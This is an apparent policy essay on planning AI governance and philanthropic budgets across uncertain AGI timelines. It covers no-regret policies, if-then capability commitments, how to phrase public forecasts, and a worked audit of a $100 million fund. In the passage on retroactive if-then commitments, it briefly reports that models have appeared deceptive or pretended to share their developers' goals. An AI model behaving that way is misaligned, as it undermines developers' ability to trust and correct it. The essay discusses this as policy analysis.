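The simplest protection is to prefer work that does some good whether AI comes early or late. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton argue for this in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight Institute published in April 2025. They expect AI to spread slowly, as electricity did, and most of the harm to come from people who use it for their own ends. They want governments to prefer policies that stay helpful, or at least harmless, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong. Above all, they recommend resilience, which means preparing so that an accident or attack does less damage.

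They call most of their proposals "no regret" policies. These include hiring more technical experts into government, protecting whistleblowers, building early warning systems and making companies report incidents. But they also want to make AI more widely available, partly through open models that anyone can download and alter. They acknowledge that this could make a superintelligence harder to control, so they advise governments to go cautiously and be ready to change course. That is difficult with an open model, because nobody can recall the copies. This part of their plan therefore relies on timelines being long and, like an emergency programme for 2028, could prove a mistake if the forecast behind it is wrong.

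Kapoor and Narayanan point out in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight Institute, 2026) that someone who gets instructions for a biological weapon from an AI still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Governments can therefore screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, which also helps against attackers who don't use AI. Restricting the AI itself would gain only a few months, they argue, because open models are about that far behind the best closed ones.

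If AI arrives early, though, those months may be most of the time available. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended, and that the American government has done little about it. In an August 2026 report, the think tank IFP describes a worse case, in which AI that automates its own development makes jumps as large as Claude Mythos every week or even every day. Defenders in some fields might then be unable to build countermeasures in time. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* adds that a gradual start doesn't show that the rest will be gradual.

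Resilience can come too late, as critics rightly say. A hospital that needs four years to replace its software gets little protection in 2028 from a programme that began in 2027. This is a reason to start sooner and also to give defenders more time, which Kapoor and Narayanan accept could be done by testing models before release. A three-month delay helps a hospital much more if it has already hired someone to make use of the time.

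Governments could also prepare to regulate without regulating yet. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) propose that they recruit experts, set up secure testing and design flexible legal powers now, because all of this takes years. They admit that the preparation would be mostly redundant if AI progress levelled off, and might not be enough if severe dangers were already appearing. They would still spend an "almost unlimited" amount on it, since they think even a 5% chance of helping would justify the money. But the same reasoning would justify nearly any proposal with a small chance of helping, so a ministry couldn't use it to choose among them, and it would have to choose because the experts are scarcer than the money.

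Under IFP's stricter test, a policy should target only serious and irreversible harms, avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, and be worth having even if AI never automates its own research. It also should not disadvantage careful companies or create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse. Experts can disagree about which policies are safe under every timeline. IFP's 23 recommendations include tighter export controls on chips and chip-making equipment, but Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay lists export controls among the policies that governments should reject. A year later, Narayanan and Kapoor called chip controls a modest step on which reasonable people can disagree.

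Flexible work is seldom the best work for any one AI timeline. Flexibility is also an unreliable criterion for choosing grants, since almost any applicant can explain why a project would be useful in every future. A funder can make the claim harder to fake by asking what the project would have achieved by the end of 2028, and what would be left of it in 2040 if its funding stopped in 2030.

### Rules that depend on what AI can do

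An if-then commitment ties protections to what a model can do instead of to the year AGI is expected. If a model can do X, its developer must have protection Y in place, and must delay the model until it does. A law that takes effect in 2028 because AGI is due that year will come too late if AGI arrives in 2027, and will look foolish if AGI is late. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023, explains it in Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024).

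His main example is an AI that can guide a novice through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon. The trigger might be an AI that gives a novice with a college education, $50,000 and six months a greater than 10% chance of success. A developer whose model had this ability could release the model only if determined users reliably failed to get such help from it. The developer could store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it.

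Nobody can safely run a full test of whether a model can give competent advice on weapons, so testers use easier tasks, such as biology questions. A model that does badly on these probably can't give such advice. But testers can miss an ability that better prompting or extra tools would bring out, so Karnofsky suggests leaving a margin by acting when a model gets close to the trigger.

People who disagree about timelines can accept the same rule. Someone who expects the ability next year expects the rule to bring strong protection next year, and someone who doesn't expect it for decades thinks the rule will require little more than testing until then. IFP hopes for a similar compromise on AI that automates AI research. If a company crossed an agreed threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power from the riskiest research to safety work or to applying existing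 AI.

Dates still matter, because if-then commitments work best if AI comes late enough for people to finish designing them. Strong security also takes a long time to build, so a company has to forecast when its models will reach the trigger. In September 2024 Karnofsky thought tests and standards might be ready to form the basis of regulation in about two years. Those two years have passed, and the companies in the White House accord have yet to agree on tests. His Carnegie Endowment essay warned that if extremely dangerous abilities came within a few years, the commitments might not be developed enough to contain them.

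Voluntary commitments have further weaknesses. Karnofsky didn't expect them to stop companies from racing towards large profits in the long run. He also suggested an escape clause for a company about to be overtaken by a less careful rival. The clause makes sense for any one company, but if every company thinks its rivals are careless, none has to stop. Even when a company acts, the effect can be smaller than it looks, as it was with OpenAI's restrictions on Astra.

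*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* describes a hypothetical promise, made in 2020, to pause AI development if a model seemed deceptive or pretended to share its developers' goals. Models have since done such things, or nearly done them, and development has continued, though nobody had actually made that promise. Perhaps the trigger would have been too cautious, or perhaps people got used to behaviour that would once have alarmed them. A commitment should therefore explain how the ability that triggers it would lead to harm, so that people can later tell which of these happened.

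Triggers like these also work better for sudden dangers than for gradual ones. No single test result will show that AI has begun to replace office workers, so a labour ministry would do better to tie its retraining budget to the number of office workers losing their jobs.

### How to state a date in public

Even people who base their rules on abilities have to talk about dates, because ministers and journalists will ask. A careful answer gives a probability, names the milestone and says in advance what would count as being wrong. Here is the kind of sentence to avoid:

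> AGI is coming in 2028, so governments have two years to get ready.

A forecaster with a fairly short timeline could say this instead:

> We think there is a 25% chance that AI will be able to do all the coding at a leading AI company by the end of 2028, and a 60% chance by the end of 2035. We are 85% confident that by the end of 2027 it will finish most week-long coding projects without help. If it can't by then, we have misjudged the pace and will publish later dates.

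The claim about 2027 is included because the other two would be hard to refute. If nothing happens in 2028, that won't show that a 25% forecast for that year was wrong, and few people will wait until 2035 to check the other one. A confident claim about a nearer date can be proved wrong soon enough to matter.

This version is longer and duller, and a newspaper will cut most of it. The probability should go right next to the date so that an editor is less likely to separate them. Including the probability may also help people take the warning seriously, as it did in warnings about snow and ice. A request for a new law is safer if it rests on what current models can do.

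Narayanan and Kapoor would object to the 25%. They argue in their Knight Institute essay that a car insurer can count past accidents and a poker player can calculate the odds, but nobody has comparable grounds for estimating the risks of AI, and experts' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. That is a good reason for a government not to restrict people's freedom based on one number, but a weaker reason for a fund to avoid numbers, because the fund has to divide its money somehow, and any division implies a probability.

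### Separate teams and paid critics

A fund's staff read the same news, so one impressive model can change all their plans in the same week. A fund can guard against this by giving its teams different planning assumptions, as Coefficient Giving does to some extent with its short-timelines team. One team might plan for AI coming in 2029 and another for 2040, each with a budget that the other can't take during the year.

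Having separate teams for early and late arrival duplicates some effort, and an institute with twelve staff is probably too small for it. It also fails if the leadership moves money between the teams after every new forecast, because the institute's plans then depend on the latest forecast again. Several small funders could get the same benefit if each specialised in a different date. If they also told one another how they planned to divide their money, they would be less likely to all stop funding work on late arrival at the same time.

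The teams may still share a mistake, so a fund should pay two well-informed critics, one who expects AI later than the fund does and one who expects it sooner. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree design a study together. Before anyone sees the results, each side has to say what results would change its mind.

Paid dissent from two good critics with a small research budget might cost $1 million a year, or only 1% of a $100 million fund. When it fails, it is usually because the fund hears the criticism and carries on as before. A board can prevent this by committing to answer the critics in writing and by letting them help decide what evidence would change the fund's spending.

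### An audit of a $100 million budget

A hypothetical fund plans to spend $100 million in 2027. An auditor asks what each grant would be worth if AI arrived by 2030 and if it arrived later, then sorts the grants into groups. The examples of early and late work partly follow Forethought.

| When the grants pay off | Amount | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Only if AI arrives by 2030 | $60 million | Safety plans for today's leading companies, rushed experiments on current models |
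| Either way | $25 million | Training researchers, incident reporting, better security |
| Only if AI arrives later | $15 million | Outreach in schools, support for junior politicians, slow theory |

The fund is spending four times as much on early arrival as on late arrival. If each doubling of the money buys the same benefit, and a dollar does equal good in both cases, that split is best for someone who gives early arrival an 80% chance. If a dollar does twice as much good in the early case, it is best for someone who gives early arrival a 67% chance. For the budget to match their beliefs, board members who privately think the chance is 35% would have to believe that a dollar does more than seven times as much good in the early case.

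Suppose the board holds back $20 million of the $60 million until a review in March 2028. Its firm commitment to short timelines falls from 60% of the budget to 40%. That is still half of the $80 million it spends before the review, so the fund still favors short timelines. The $20 million should come from grants where a delay would do the least harm, such as later payments to a group that can't hire any faster.

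Staging means the fund will still have money to act if it learns something important in 2027. But grantees can't offer secure jobs with money that may never come, so good candidates may go elsewhere. The review can also become a formality, especially if the people who chose the grants present the evidence. The board should therefore write down the tests before it holds back the money. Here is one possible set, though a real fund would have to debate the thresholds.

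| What the review examines | Result that favours early work | Result that favours later work |
|---|---|---|
| Gain on Epoch AI's capabilities index during 2027, against a trend of about 14 points a year | More than 20 points | Fewer than 8 points |
| AI research inside the leading companies, checked by outsiders | Agents finish most week-long tasks without human help | People still have to step in on most day-long tasks |
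| Ordinary office projects with no clear right answer | AI finishes most week-long projects to a professional standard | AI fails most of them, even if its test scores are high |

The index is meant to settle whether AI progress has sped up, which was still unclear in August 2026. According to IFP, Anthropic's tests suggested that its Mythos models had set a faster trend, while Epoch AI's independent measurements showed no recent speedup. The office projects test whether progress in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers, carries over to messier work. The fund would probably have to pay for this trial itself and should start it early in 2027.

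If at least two tests favour early work and none favours later work, the $20 million goes to the short-timeline grants. If at least two favour later work and none favours early work, it goes to projects such as theory and outreach. Otherwise, it goes to work that is useful either way, so that an unclear review doesn't lead to another year of waiting. If, before March 2028, two of the tests favour early work, the board should release the money at once. Neither a company head's new prediction nor a fall in AI share prices should count as evidence.

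### When hedging wastes the years that matter most

Someone who expects transformative AI in 2028 will object that the fund is holding money back in the year it could do the most good. The objection is sometimes right, and a rough calculation shows when.

Assume that a dollar does equal good in its own case and none in the other. Call the chance of early arrival *p*, and let *d* be the share of its value that early work loses by waiting for the review. Waiting costs later work nothing. Spending the money on early work now is then worth *p* per dollar. If the review gives the right answer with probability *a*, waiting is worth *a* × ((1 − *d*)*p* + (1 − *p*)). Waiting is therefore better when

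*a* > *p* ÷ (1 − *dp*).

| Chance of early arrival | Accuracy needed if waiting loses a quarter of the value | Accuracy needed if waiting loses half |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 57% | 67% |
| 70% | 85% | Even a perfect review isn't worth waiting for |

A fund that gives early AI a 50% chance can gain a lot from a mediocre review, but one that gives it 70% needs a very good review. There is little reason to expect one, since most forecasters misjudged the past 18 months. The 70% fund should therefore spend now on anything that would lose much of its value by waiting, and stage only the grants that would lose almost none. The case for spending now is even stronger if a dollar does more good when AI comes early.

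The objection is also strong when an opportunity won't last. Forethought notes that AI safety researchers have close ties to today's leading companies and will probably have less influence if a government or a Chinese project takes the lead. A company that asks for help with its safety tests this spring may not ask again in 2028. The objection is much weaker when a grantee couldn't spend the money before the review anyway.

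The case for planning around a single arrival date is strongest for individuals. A fund can divide its money between projects that assume AI arrives in 2029 and projects that assume 2040, but a researcher who splits each week between two unrelated projects may do both badly. Someone who can start useful work tomorrow may be right to spend the next two years on work that assumes AI comes early, as long as other people are preparing for later dates.
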